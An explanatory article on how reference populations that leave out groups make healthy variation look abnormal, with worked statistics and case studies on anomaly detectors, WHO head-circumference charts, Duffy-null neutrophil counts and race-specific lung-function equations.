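# Healthy variation flagged as abnormal: errors from reference populations that leave groups out

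## How a system learns what is normal, and how a missing group is misjudged

Doctors, engineers and farmers often decide that something is wrong by measuring how far it is from normal. A laboratory flags a blood count below its usual range, and a nurse refers a baby whose head size is above the top line of the growth chart. What counts as normal was set by measuring a particular group of people, animals or machines, called the reference population. When a healthy group is missing from the reference population, or has only a few members in it, the group's ordinary variation can be mistaken for a fault, and its real faults can be missed. Either mistake is a baseline-norm error.

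Timbrell (2024) recounts in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* that before the 1960s, each clinical laboratory worked out its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of patients. In 1969, Gräsbeck and Saris proposed instead measuring properly chosen healthy people and taking the middle 95% of their results. Laboratories still supply this range, called the reference interval, beside a patient's result. Timbrell objects to the older name because "normal" can mean healthy, common, desirable or harmless, and the range shows only which values are common.

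### The four steps

Reference intervals, growth charts and fraud alarms all follow the same procedure. Someone chooses a reference population, summarises it, computes how far a new case is from the summary, and flags the case if that distance exceeds a threshold.

For a blood test, choosing means recruiting people whose medical history and examination suggest no relevant disease. The guideline in current use asks for at least 120 of them. The summary is a mean and a standard deviation or, where the values are lopsided, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. With 120 people only three lie beyond each limit, so a few individuals fix where the limits fall. The distance is a deviation score, commonly the z-score:

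z = (x − m) / s

where x is the new value, m the reference mean and s the reference standard deviation. A threshold of 2 in either direction encloses about 95% of the reference population.

A normative model, such as a growth chart or a newer model of brain anatomy, predicts the normal range from traits like age and sex. An anomaly detector is fitted mainly or only to normal cases and flags whatever differs from them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) puts these detectors into a common form. Let p(x) be the probability density of normal cases, meaning how thickly they cluster around x. An anomaly is any x for which p(x) ≤ τ, where τ is the threshold. In most applications p is unknown, so the detector has to estimate it from the available data. A typical score is −log p(x), which grows as x becomes rarer.

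Such a score measures only rarity. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a detector fitted to cats. It should flag a dog, but a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, also falls in a region of low density, and essentially the same methods find both.

Whoever sets the threshold also chooses how many normal cases to flag. A reference interval is built to exclude 5% of disease-free people, and Timbrell notes that a healthy person who takes ten independent tests has only a 60% chance of falling within all ten intervals. Those percentages hold for people who resemble the reference population. For anyone else, the share flagged could be much higher or lower, and no one could tell from the reference data alone.

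### A worked example

The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that a system flags, and sensitivity is the share of ill cases that it flags. Both depend on the threshold, and a stricter definition of normal raises both. The AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

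Take a measurement that follows a bell curve in the reference population, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and flag anything beyond 2 in either direction. For a healthy group with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share flagged is

Φ((−2 − μ)/σ) + 1 − Φ((2 − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For the reference population itself this comes to 4.6%.

Suppose the reference population left out a healthy group whose values run one unit lower, with the same spread. The lower cut-off is only one standard deviation below this group's mean, so 15.9% of its healthy members fall below it. Another 0.1% exceed the upper cut-off, so the system flags 16.0% of them, three and a half times the intended rate. If the group makes up 5% of the people tested, the overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 4.6% + 0.05 × 16.0%, or about 5.1%. An auditor who looked only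 at the overall rate would find it half a percentage point too high and might well accept it, even though the group receives nearly one in six of all false positives.

The loss of sensitivity is larger. If illness adds 3 to the value, ill members of the reference group average 3, and 84% of them exceed the cut-off. Ill members of the shifted group average −1 + 3 = 2, which is exactly the cut-off, so the system detects 50% of them.

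| Group | Healthy members flagged | Ill members caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 4.6% | 84% |
| Shifted (mean −1, standard deviation 1) | 16.0% | 50% |
| Wider (mean 0, standard deviation 1.5) | 18.2% | 75% |

The group in the last row has the same average as the reference population but a wider spread, so the system flags 18.2% of its healthy members. Comparing the averages would not reveal this problem.

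The errors also depend on whether the illness raises or lowers the value. If it lowered the value by 3, the shifted group's patients would average −4 and the system would catch 98% of them, with false alarms still at 16%. Vitamin B12 may be a real example of the more harmful case, in which a group's healthy values are shifted in the opposite direction from the disease and the system misses more patients. Timbrell reports that Black people tend to have higher B12 concentrations, that most reference intervals come from white populations, and that doctors have probably missed deficiencies as a result.

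These errors may not show up in the AUROC. If only high values count as suspicious, the AUROC is 0.98 within both the reference group and the shifted group, because shifting all the values in a group by the same amount doesn't change their order. Yet the common threshold catches 84% of the ill in the reference group and 50% in the shifted group.

Adding the shifted group to the reference population in proportion to its numbers also helps little. If the group makes up 5% of the pool, the pooled mean becomes −0.05 and the standard deviation 1.02. A range of two standard deviations either side of that mean still excludes about 14% of the group's healthy members, nearly as many as if the group had been left out.

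### Head measurements, and detectors that do better

The same arithmetic applies to children's head size. The World Health Organization (WHO) published growth charts in 2006 from a study of well-off, breastfed children in six cities, one each in Brazil, Ghana, India, Norway, Oman and the United States. The WHO calls the charts a standard, meaning that they show how children everywhere should grow, whereas a reference shows how children in a particular place do grow. *Worldwide variation in human growth and the World Health Organization growth standards* (Natale and Rajagopalan, 2014) compared the study with data from 55 countries or ethnic groups. In many of them, the mean head circumference was 0.5 to 1 standard deviation above the WHO mean.

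A growth chart is designed so that 3% of children lie above the 97th centile and 3% below the 3rd. If a group's average is half a standard deviation higher than the reference average, a normal distribution puts 8.4% of the group above the upper line. In *World variation in head circumference for children from birth to 5 years*, Hui, Ho and colleagues (2023) applied the WHO lines to twelve sets of national or regional data and found 8–9% of children above the upper line at ages one and two, and 2% below the lower one. Among Japanese babies aged one month, however, 14% were below the lower line, so a single corrected cut-off would not fix the chart.

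Pooling two groups can have a similar effect even when both are well represented. Male fetuses' heads are on average 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations larger than female fetuses' heads, but most ultrasound charts don't account for sex. In *Differing prevalence of microcephaly and macrocephaly in male and female fetuses*, Brawley, Schaefer and colleagues (2023) applied three such charts to 6,192 scans from one Pennsylvania hospital. Depending on the chart, 1.4–1.6% of female fetuses fell below the 3rd centile, compared with 0.3–0.5% of male fetuses.

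A growth chart fits one curve to everybody, but more flexible detectors can avoid some of the errors this causes. In *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024) simulated two groups of 1,000 and raised one group's average on the measurements that indicate abnormality. This did not lead the detectors to misjudge that group as long as other features clearly separated the two, because the detectors could then treat each group as its own cluster. Detectors cannot do this for a group with no members in the data.

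Thinning out one group did increase false alarms, but which group they affected depended on the method. An isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest, raised more false alarms in the scarce group. So did an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds each case, then scores it by the rebuilding error. Scarce cases have little influence on its training, so it rebuilds them badly. The local outlier factor, which compares each point with its nearest neighbours, instead raised more false alarms in the larger group.

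A fourth detector, with fairness terms built into its training, withstood the thinning, but this was only one method tested on simulated data. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that most detectors with fairness constraints still flag most normal members of a minority when the majority is much larger.

### Wrong labels and real differences in disease

Groups can fare differently for reasons unrelated to the norm, such as bad labelling. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of a language model that turns radiology reports into disease labels less accurately in some languages than in others. To test the effect of such errors, they relabelled a random 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, trained classifiers on the result and checked them against the correct labels. Accuracy fell for the mislabelled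 group where a model could easily detect group membership from the image. Where it could not, they found no significant loss, because the model learned a shared rule mostly from correct labels.

Better labels would fix that fault, but they would not help the shifted group in the worked example, where nobody was mislabelled. Labelling errors can still distort the norm for everybody, because patients wrongly recorded as healthy may enter the reference population.

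A disease may also be more common in one group than another. Suppose two groups share the reference distribution exactly, but 5% of one group is ill and 20% of the other. The system flags 8.5% of the first group and 20.5% of the second, although its false positive rate is 4.6% and its sensitivity 84% in both. The extra flags are correct. Ding and colleagues accordingly compare the flag rate with the base rate, the share of each group that is truly abnormal. A difference in two groups' overall flag rates is weak evidence of a baseline-norm error, much weaker than a difference in flag rates among their healthy members.

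In Jones and Glocker's scheme, baseline-norm error is closest to a presentation disparity, where the same underlying state looks different in different groups. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) points out that such differences may be biological and legitimate. A model may then do better by using group membership than by ignoring it, and unequal accuracy is not by itself a sign of bias.

### Which group, and who says it is healthy

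Using group membership requires choosing which group to use. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes this reference class problem as arising when the probability of something changes with how one classifies it. Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, imagine two men with kidney cancer that has spread to the brain. John is 34, white, poor and unmarried, lives in rural Michigan, exercises and sometimes smokes. Jim is 68, black, well-off and married, lives in New York, drinks heavily and does not smoke. A standard prognostic tool could give them the same score, though each belongs to many groups with different survival rates, some of which would raise his estimated chance of survival and others lower it. Norms also depend on the group chosen. A narrower group may fit a person better, but it holds fewer people, so its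 norm is less certain. According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions made together but cannot solve it for one individual.

In *What is it to be healthy?* (2007), the philosopher Elselijn Kingma raises a harder version of this problem for Christopher Boorse, who defines health as functioning typical of one's age, sex and race. Kingma agrees that some grouping is necessary, because a testosterone level normal for men is generally a sign of disease in a woman. But if uncommonly heavy drinkers had their own norm, their damaged livers would count as normal. Everyone rejects this grouping because they already believe heavy drinkers' livers are diseased, and a definition of health that relies on that belief is circular. Kingma concludes that no empirical fact determines which groups are permitted.

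*Health and Reference Classes* (2020) replies that the charge of circularity demands too much of a theory. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) sides with Kingma. It gives the example of physicians who, when diagnosing low bone density in children, adjust the comparison group using what they already know about health and disease.

Whether or not Boorse's definition holds up, anyone who suspects a baseline-norm error still has to find out whether the unusual group is healthy. The deviation score cannot settle this. Brawley and colleagues know of no evidence that the diseases behind very small heads are more common in girls, so the charts are more likely to be at fault, but the study did not follow the babies after birth. Hui and colleagues also counted children beyond a cutoff without checking which of them were ill. Follow-up provides the most direct evidence. If members of the group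 with "abnormal" values fall ill no more often than members with "normal" ones, the norm is probably wrong, but if they fall ill more often, a separate norm would have hidden their disease.

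## Blood counts: healthy people recorded as short of white cells

Researchers have done this kind of follow-up for the neutrophil count, one of the most common blood results. Neutrophils are the most numerous white blood cells and among the first to attack invading bacteria, so people with very few can die of infections that others fight off easily. Doctors call a shortage neutropenia and usually diagnose it below 1,500 neutrophils per microlitre of blood, though many laboratories set their lower limit at 2,000 or higher. But many healthy people of African or Arabian descent have counts below these limits for a known genetic reason.

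### A variant that moves neutrophils out of the blood

The cause is rs2814778, a one-letter change in the stretch of DNA that switches on the gene ACKR1 in red blood cells. This gene encodes a protein called the Duffy antigen. People who inherit the change from both parents have none of the protein on their red cells, although other tissues still make it. Blood banks class these people as Duffy-null. The malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* uses the Duffy antigen to enter red cells, so Duffy-null people are partly protected, and the variant became common where the parasite was widespread.

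*Multinational Assessment of Absolute Neutrophil Counts and White Blood Cell Counts* (Hibbs, Chipare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80–100% of people in West Africa are Duffy-null, compared with more than half in some parts of the Middle East and under 1% of people of European, South Asian or East Asian ancestry. VUMC News (2022) reported a share of 65% among 3,739 Black patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The share can also vary widely within one region. *The Duffy-null phenotype in Saudi Arabia* (Madkhali, 2026) collects surveys of blood donors that found 78% in Jazan, in the south-west, 27% in the north and 3% in neighbouring Kuwait.

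A blood test counts only the neutrophils in circulation. In mice without the Duffy antigen on their red cells, the bone marrow makes unusual neutrophils, which leave the bloodstream and collect in the spleen. If the same happens in people, the count falls while the body's total stays the same. Hibbs and colleagues cite evidence that Duffy-null people have normal bone marrow and a normal total of neutrophils. WMDA, an international association of stem-cell donor registries, says they make enough neutrophils in response to infection, stress or a marrow-stimulating drug.

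Legge, Christensen and colleagues (2020), in *The Duffy-null genotype and risk of infection*, measured the difference in UK Biobank, a research database of about 500,000 volunteers. Black Duffy-null participants averaged 2,820 neutrophils per microlitre, while participants of other ethnicities who were not Duffy-null averaged 4,220. The gap is about one standard deviation, as in the earlier worked example, and its effect was similar. In the Duffy-null group, 21% fell below the UK's lower limit of 2,000, compared with 1.6% of the others.

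The upper limit, 7,500 in the UK, also fits Duffy-null people badly. Only 0.2% of them exceeded it, compared with 2.4% of the others. Bacterial infections usually raise the count, so a Duffy-null patient's count could double from 2,800 to 5,600 and still look normal. Legge and colleagues did not examine whether doctors miss infections this way.

### Reference intervals for Duffy-null people

The usual limits don't reflect this difference because, as the American Society of Hematology (ASH) explains, the reference population often consists of people of European or Asian descent, nearly all of whom have the Duffy antigen. Hibbs and colleagues point out that a laboratory can also adopt another laboratory's interval after checking it on as few as 20 people.

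When Hibbs and colleagues began, the only published reference interval for Duffy-null people came from 120 Black primary-care patients in Boston. The researchers combined those patients with healthy Duffy-null blood donors from Namibia, Saudi Arabia and the UK, about 900 people in all. They then took the middle 95% of counts in each country as the reference interval.

| Country | People | Median count | Middle 95% | Local lower limit | Below local limit | Below 1,500 |
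|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 122 | 2,470 | 820–6,370 | 2,000 | 27.9% | 13.1% |
| Saudi Arabia | 169 | 2,480 | 1,140–5,290 | 2,500 | 50.9% | 9.5% |
| UK | 488 | 2,555 | 1,205–5,365 | 2,000 | 26.0% | 8.4% |
| US | 120 | 2,820 | 1,210–5,390 | 1,920 | 21.7% | 9.2% |

A lower limit that fitted these people would flag 2.5% of them. The limits in use flagged between 22% and 51%, and the limits for white cells as a whole flagged 10–18%. The Saudi figure is the highest mainly because the hospital in Jazan used a limit of 2,500, just above the donors' median. The limit of 2,000 used in Namibia and the UK would have flagged between a quarter and a third of them. Most of Jazan's donors are Duffy-null, so the hospital's limit does not fit the local majority.

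The four sets of counts did not differ significantly, and pooling them gave an interval of about 1,205 to 5,422, but samples this small could hide real differences between countries. The Namibian lower limit of 820 depends on about three people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 550 to 1,290. All but two of the Saudi donors were men, who tend to have slightly lower counts than women, and the study used a single count from each person.

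A newer interval from Alabama may have a problem with its own reference population. *Establishing Reference Intervals for White Blood Cell and Absolute Neutrophil Counts* (Barouqa, Ashfaq and colleagues, 2026) used six years of hospital records to find patients who had had both a blood count and blood-group typing, then kept 122 Duffy-null patients with no relevant disease or drug. The lower limit was 1,010, fairly close to the others, but the median was only 1,450, more than 1,000 below every median in the table. Doctors may have ordered typing for some of these patients because their counts were low, which would lower the whole interval. A project at 23 US sites also put the lower limit near 1,000 for adults, and at 500 to 900 for children, depending on age, according to HemeTalks, an ASH podcast.

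### Do low counts bring more infections?

These intervals describe healthy people only if the people near the bottom are healthy. Legge and colleagues compared the infection records of 7,626 Black participants in UK Biobank. Of those who were Duffy-null, 18.7% had had an infection, compared with 22.2% of the rest. After adjustment for age, sex, deprivation and ancestry, the Duffy-null participants' risk was 4% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% lower to 13% higher. Among 281 young people of African parentage in Denmark, followed for about seven years, 51.6% of each group had an infection.

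Those averages include many Duffy-null people whose counts were still above 2,000. Legge and colleagues therefore also grouped UK Biobank participants of all ethnicities by neutrophil count.

| Neutrophils per microlitre | Duffy-null people with an infection | Others with an infection |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000–7,500 | 18.8% of 5,523 | 19.6% of 444,715 |
| 1,500–2,000 | 17.4% of 1,115 | 18.8% of 5,659 |
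| 1,000–1,500 | 22.0% of 323 | 24.1% of 990 |
| Below 1,000 | 28.2% of 39 | 23.5% of 718 |

Among both Duffy-null people and everyone else, those with counts between 1,500 and 2,000 had no more infections than those with higher counts, so 2,000 seems a poor threshold for flagging low counts in either group.

The evidence is much weaker for counts below 1,500. For Duffy-null people with counts between 1,000 and 1,500, the estimated risk was 17% higher than for those in the usual range, but the confidence interval ran from 8% lower to 48% higher. That interval includes the 25% increase estimated for everyone else. The study therefore does not show that a count of 1,200 is safer in a Duffy-null person than in anyone else, even though the new lower limit is about 1,200. It also relied on a single count from the day each person joined, and viral infections can lower the count.

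Other work is reassuring. In *Characterization of the phenotypic consequences of the Duffy-null genotype*, Hysong, Shuey and colleagues (2025) looked for links between the genotype and more than 1,400 clinical conditions. They found a reproducible link only with white cell counts and none with any disease. Madkhali describes a study of 115 children with low neutrophils and otherwise normal blood counts. The Duffy variant explained the low counts in 49 children, 29 of whom had counts below 500, which doctors class as severe. Infections were no more frequent over a median of 2.5 years, though the study was too small to rule out a modest increase in risk.

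### Biopsies, referrals and lost treatment

A doctor who suspects disease behind a low count may order a bone marrow biopsy, which involves pushing a needle into the hip bone. Borinstein, Agamasu and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency of benign neutropenia among Black versus White individuals*, reviewed 172 patients at Vanderbilt who had a biopsy to investigate low neutrophils. The result was normal for 40 of 42 Black patients (95%) and 89 of 130 white patients (68%). Haematologists eventually judged the low count harmless in 60% of the Black patients and 9% of the white ones. The Black patients also had milder shortages, with a median neutrophil count of 830, compared with 460 for the white patients. Only one of the Black patients had a Duffy test on record. That test usually costs less than $200, and a biopsy at the hospital costs about $6,000.

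Reference intervals may not explain all of the needless biopsies. Among patients with a low count but no other worrying sign, biopsies were normal for 16 of 17 Black patients and 29 of 32 white patients. Doctors may therefore order biopsies too readily for an isolated low count, whatever the patient's race. An earlier study at three hospitals, cited by Borinstein and colleagues, links the problem more directly to the Duffy-null variant. Of the Black patients biopsied solely for a low white cell count, 97% were Duffy-null, and 97% of the biopsies in Duffy-null patients found nothing serious.

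Other patients see a specialist but don't have a biopsy. *Incidence of Typical Neutrophil Count With Fy(a-b-) Status Among Hematology Referrals* (Parekh, Lerner and colleagues, 2025) covers 78 patients referred to a Boston clinic for neutropenia. The clinic attributed the low count to Duffy-null status in 50 of them (64%). It tested 33 of those 50, and 32 were Duffy-null. Laboratory tests for these patients cost an average of about $364 per visit.

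A low count can also lead doctors to stop a patient's medication. Doctors prescribe the antipsychotic clozapine when other drugs have failed to control schizophrenia. It occasionally causes a dangerous fall in neutrophils, so patients need regular blood tests and may have to stop taking it if the count drops too far. *Systematic Duffy phenotyping reveals high prevalence of Duffy-null genotype among neutropenic patients* (Saiz Sierra, Ferrando Núñez and colleagues, 2026) states that doctors wrongly withdraw clozapine from people with undiagnosed benign low counts. It cites a finding that 24% of patients on long-term clozapine had such counts. These patients are at risk of losing the drug, but the figure doesn't show how many have lost it. Madkhali notes that a British consortium now recommends testing ACKR1 before treatment starts and using different thresholds for Duffy-null patients, though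 the National Health Service does not yet offer the test routinely.

*Neutrophil count reference range for Duffy-null patients proposed*, a CLN news item for laboratory staff, describes a study that compared ordinary limits with limits adjusted for Duffy status in people taking drugs that suppress the immune system, 35 on azathioprine and 91 on methotrexate. Under ordinary limits, Duffy-null patients had 7.5 times the odds of an abnormal count on azathioprine and 4.4 times on methotrexate. Under the adjusted limits, the differences were no longer statistically significant, although a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

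Cancer trials often require a minimum neutrophil count because chemotherapy lowers the count. Parekh and colleagues cite a finding that 41.4% of prostate cancer trials excluded men with counts typical of Duffy-null people. The number of people excluded depends heavily on the limit. Saiz Sierra and colleagues say that limits of 1,500 to 2,000 would exclude 20–30% of Duffy-null people, but the four-country data support that figure only for a limit of 2,000. Between 8% and 13% of healthy Duffy-null people fell below 1,500. *Medical haematology trial eligibility and the Duffy null‐associated neutrophil count* (Tsiamita, Aiken and colleagues, 2025) mentions a US cohort in which 10% did.

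### Why blood group is a better guide than race or birthplace

Doctors used to call these low counts "benign ethnic neutropenia". Merz, Story and colleagues (2023) proposed "Duffy-null associated neutrophil count" because the old name presents a healthy trait as a disorder and ties it to ethnicity rather than to a biological marker. ASH has adopted the new name. The European Hematology Association recommends "ACKR1/DARC-associated neutropenia", which includes the gene's current and former names but keeps "neutropenia", the word for an abnormal shortage of neutrophils.

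Counts differ by Duffy status, and once a doctor knows that status, a patient's ethnicity adds very little information. Among healthy Black adults, Merz and colleagues found a median count of 2,820 in those who were Duffy-null and 5,005 in those who were not. In Legge and colleagues' UK Biobank data, Duffy-null participants averaged 2,820 if they were Black and 2,790 if they belonged to another ethnic group. Participants who were not Duffy-null averaged 4,430 and 4,220, respectively.

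Using race in place of a Duffy test would misclassify many people. In the research database of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, Hibbs and colleagues found that 36% of Black participants were not Duffy-null, while about 17% of Duffy-null participants did not identify as Black. A lower limit for Black patients would still flag healthy Duffy-null people who are not Black, and it could lead doctors to overlook a real shortage in Black patients who are not Duffy-null.

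Birthplace is also an imperfect guide to who is Duffy-null. Saiz Sierra and colleagues tested 269 patients in Spain who had counts below 1,500 and whose origins made the variant likely. All 109 patients from Gambia and Senegal were Duffy-null, but so were 26 of the 36 born in Spain, and a doctor relying on birthplace might have missed them. Another 36 patients were not Duffy-null, and several of them were found to have an autoimmune disease, a viral infection or some other cause that the first examination had not revealed.

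Broader regional labels are even less useful. CLN puts the share of Duffy-null people in the Middle East at 4% and WMDA puts it at about 20%, but neither figure would help a doctor in Jazan. WBAP's *New Study Questions How Labs Define A ‘Normal’ Blood Count* (2026) describes a comparison of blood-count intervals from 28 countries that found no stable geographic pattern.

A Duffy test cannot show that a particular patient is well, since Duffy-null people can also develop leukaemia or react badly to a drug. Knowing why a group's values are unusual also does not prove that the values are healthy. Heavy drinking, for example, can explain abnormal liver results without making them healthy. The case for a separate Duffy-null norm therefore depends on the infection records. Such a norm is unusually easy to put into practice because a cheap test identifies the people it applies to, whereas lung-function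 equations that adjust for race have no such marker to use in place of race.

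## Lung tests: when a separate norm may hide disease

Lung specialists long ago adopted a separate norm for Black patients, because apparently healthy Black people had lower results. Haematologists are starting to do the same for Duffy-null patients. Many lung specialists now suspect that their separate norm has been hiding disease, and in 2023 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), a professional body for lung medicine, advised laboratories to abandon it.

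### How laboratories score a breath

In spirometry, the most common lung test, a person breathes in fully and then blows into a tube as hard and for as long as possible. The machine records the total volume blown out, called the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the volume blown out in the first second, called FEV1. When the airways are narrowed, as in asthma, the lungs empty slowly and FEV1 is an unusually small fraction of FVC, a pattern called obstruction. Lungs with restriction empty at a normal speed but hold too little air. A low FVC only suggests restriction, so the laboratory confirms it by measuring total lung capacity, which includes the air left after a full breath out.

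A reference equation predicts the results of healthy people of the patient's age, sex and height, and the laboratory uses it to convert the patient's result into a z-score. Only low values of these measurements suggest impairment, so the threshold, called the lower limit of normal, is the fifth centile of the reference population, or a z-score of −1.645.

*Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the reference populations of the 1960s were mainly white men. In the 1970s, US cotton mills were rejecting some Black applicants because their lungs were smaller than the job required. To stop this, the federal workplace safety regulator ordered that predicted values for Black applicants be multiplied by 0.85.

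In 2012 the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research group, published separate equations for white, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. It fitted the equations to data from 74,187 people who reported no smoking and no respiratory symptoms. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry* (Graham, Marcoux and colleagues, 2025), 77.4% of them had European ancestry and 4.8% were African American.

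GLI Global, the equation that the ATS now recommends, is based on data from the same people but does not use the patient's race. Its developers weighted the data so that the four groups count equally, which means one African American volunteer counts about as much as 16 Europeans. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025), in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, point out that the usual label, "race-neutral", describes only how a laboratory chooses the equation. The equation is still a blend of the four groups.

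### Who changes category

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) applied both sets of equations to 8,431 patients at one academic hospital. Switching to GLI Global raised the share classified as having restriction from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and lowered it from 22.6% to 18.0% among white patients. The share classified as having obstruction barely changed, because that classification depends on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which differs little between the groups.

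Whether the extra diagnoses are right depends on how healthy the reference population was. If the 2012 equation describes healthy Black people correctly, 5% of them fall below its limit for FVC. GLI Global lowered Black patients' FVC z-scores by an average of 0.46, and the same drop among healthy Black people would put about 12% of them below the limit. The share of healthy white people below the limit would fall from 5% to about 2%, since white patients' scores rose by 0.42. But if the 2012 norm came partly from people with damaged lungs, some of the Black patients flagged only by GLI Global are ill.

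The lung capacity test does little to show whether a separate norm hides disease. Moffett and colleagues diagnosed restriction only when both FVC and total lung capacity were low, but their limit for capacity came from an equation based only on white people. The 291 Black patients newly diagnosed with restriction already had capacities below that limit.

GLI Global covers only spirometry. DeCato and Hegewald (2024) note in *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* that the GLI equations for lung volume and gas transfer (how readily gas passes from the lungs into the blood) both come from white populations. A laboratory that adopts the full GLI set therefore compares Black patients' results on these two tests with a reference population that includes no Black people.

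*Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Russell, Han and colleagues, 2026) estimated the effect at Grady Memorial, a safety-net hospital in Atlanta, by rescoring tests from 7,877 patients, 89% of them Black.

| Measurement | Black patients flagged, old → new | White patients flagged, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| FEV1 | 37.4% → 52.1% | 48.0% → 38.0% |
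| FVC | 32.4% → 48.4% | 38.0% → 26.1% |
| Total lung capacity | 6.7% → 40.8% | 12.7% → 17.8% |
| Gas transfer | 30.3% → 45.3% | no significant change |

The share of Black patients with restriction rose from 6.1% to 36.6%. Much of this increase is specific to the hospital's old method. Its lung-volume equation for men dated from 1964 and came from a "healthy" sample with many smokers, and the laboratory also lowered the predicted volumes of Black patients by 12%. The share rose by only five percentage points among White patients, who had no such correction, so ending the correction probably explains most of the increase among Black patients. Russell and colleagues did not check which of the reclassified patients were ill.

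### The argument that a separate norm hides harm

In Newswise's *ATS Publishes Official Statement on Race, Ethnicity and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Nirav Bhakta, who led the statement, argues that race-specific equations make differences look normal and so draw attention away from causes that people could change. Volunteers only had to be non-smokers without symptoms to enter the GLI reference population, so someone who grew up malnourished or breathing polluted air could qualify. If more Black than white volunteers had such a history, their results would lower the Black average and, with it, the limit of normal. Kingma's imaginary norm for heavy drinkers would hide liver damage in the same way.

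A calculation shows how much disease a separate norm could hide. Suppose two groups would have identical lungs if nothing had harmed them, but 40% of the volunteers in one group have lost one standard deviation of lung function. A separate fifth-centile limit for that group would fall about 2.2 standard deviations below the healthy average, instead of 1.645. It would flag 11% of the damaged volunteers, while the common limit would flag 26%. The group's undamaged members would benefit, because only about 1% would be flagged instead of 5%.

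Living conditions appear to affect the lungs. Marciniuk and colleagues describe a study of more than 1,000 children in three African countries, in which the malnourished children had significantly lower lung function. Another study found differences in lung function between rural and urban children in India, but none between children in Indian cities and children of South Asian descent in London.

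Studies of death rates also favour a common norm. Burney and Hooper, whose work Marciniuk and colleagues review, followed about 7,500 middle-aged Americans and found that a given FVC in litres carried the same risk of death for Black and white participants. With race-specific norms, Black participants appeared to die more often than white participants with the same score, because their FVC was smaller at that score. Gaffney and colleagues found the same pattern in a national survey. But deaths from all causes also reflect poverty and poor medical care. Black participants might have had healthier lungs than white participants with the same FVC but faced more of these other risks, and the two could have cancelled out.

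Scans give more direct evidence because they show damage in the lungs themselves. Among people whose lung function was normal by race-specific equations, Liu and colleagues found substantially more emphysema, a destruction of the air sacs, in Black participants than in white ones. The gap narrowed when they used a race-neutral equation. The race-specific equations had therefore classed some people with damaged lungs as normal, though this finding does not show what share of all reclassified patients have such damage.

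Other studies have found only that race-specific equations do no better. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) reports this for breathlessness and chest scans. Such results are little help in deciding where the threshold should be, because they can stay the same when a whole group's scores shift, as with the AUROC in the earlier worked example.

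### Did the reclassified patients get worse?

Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, tracked reclassified patients over time. They used records from 24,662 people, 988 of them Black, who had spirometry at least twice at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. GLI Global changed the FEV1 classification of 110 Black patients from normal to abnormal and that of 1,808 white patients from abnormal to normal. If the old equation had been hiding disease, the reclassified Black patients should have lost lung function faster than those who were normal under both equations.

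| FEV1 category | Yearly change, Black patients | Yearly change, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal by both equations | −1.59% | −1.97% |
| Reclassified by GLI Global | −2.06% | −1.82% |
| Abnormal by both equations | −1.89% | −2.45% |

Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new categories are probably accurate, since the reclassified Black patients resembled the ill group and the reclassified white patients resembled the healthy one. The differences were in that direction but were not statistically significant. For the reclassified Black patients, the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.47% to −0.64%, which easily includes the averages of both the ill and healthy groups. Those averages differed by only 0.3 percentage points a year, so the rate of decline was a poor way to tell which group the reclassified patients belonged with.

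The FVC results did not show the same pattern. Reclassified Black patients lost 1.08% a year, about the same as the 1.16% lost by those with a normal FVC under both equations. Among white patients, those with an abnormal FVC under both equations declined the slowest. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or stopped coming, which would leave the more stable ones in the data, but they had no death records to check this. All their patients had been tested more than once, often because a doctor was worried, so the results may not apply to a healthy person who takes a single test for a job.

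### The argument that a single norm creates false alarms

People who favor separate norms think at least some of the difference is healthy variation. At the same height, a person with longer legs and a shorter trunk has less room for lungs. Marciniuk and colleagues reviewed seven studies that accounted for social circumstances, and most of these studies also measured sitting height or chest size. These factors explained part of the gap between groups but never all of it. In US data, sitting height explained more of the variation than education and poverty did. Among about 1,900 London schoolchildren, ethnic differences remained after the researchers adjusted for chest size and family wealth.

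The ratio of FEV1 to FVC was similar across groups in these studies, which suggests smaller lungs rather than blocked airways. But smaller lungs could still result from poor growth in childhood. A reanalysis of the US data also found that the rules for choosing "healthy" volunteers excluded people unevenly by race and education, which could make social factors look less important than they are.

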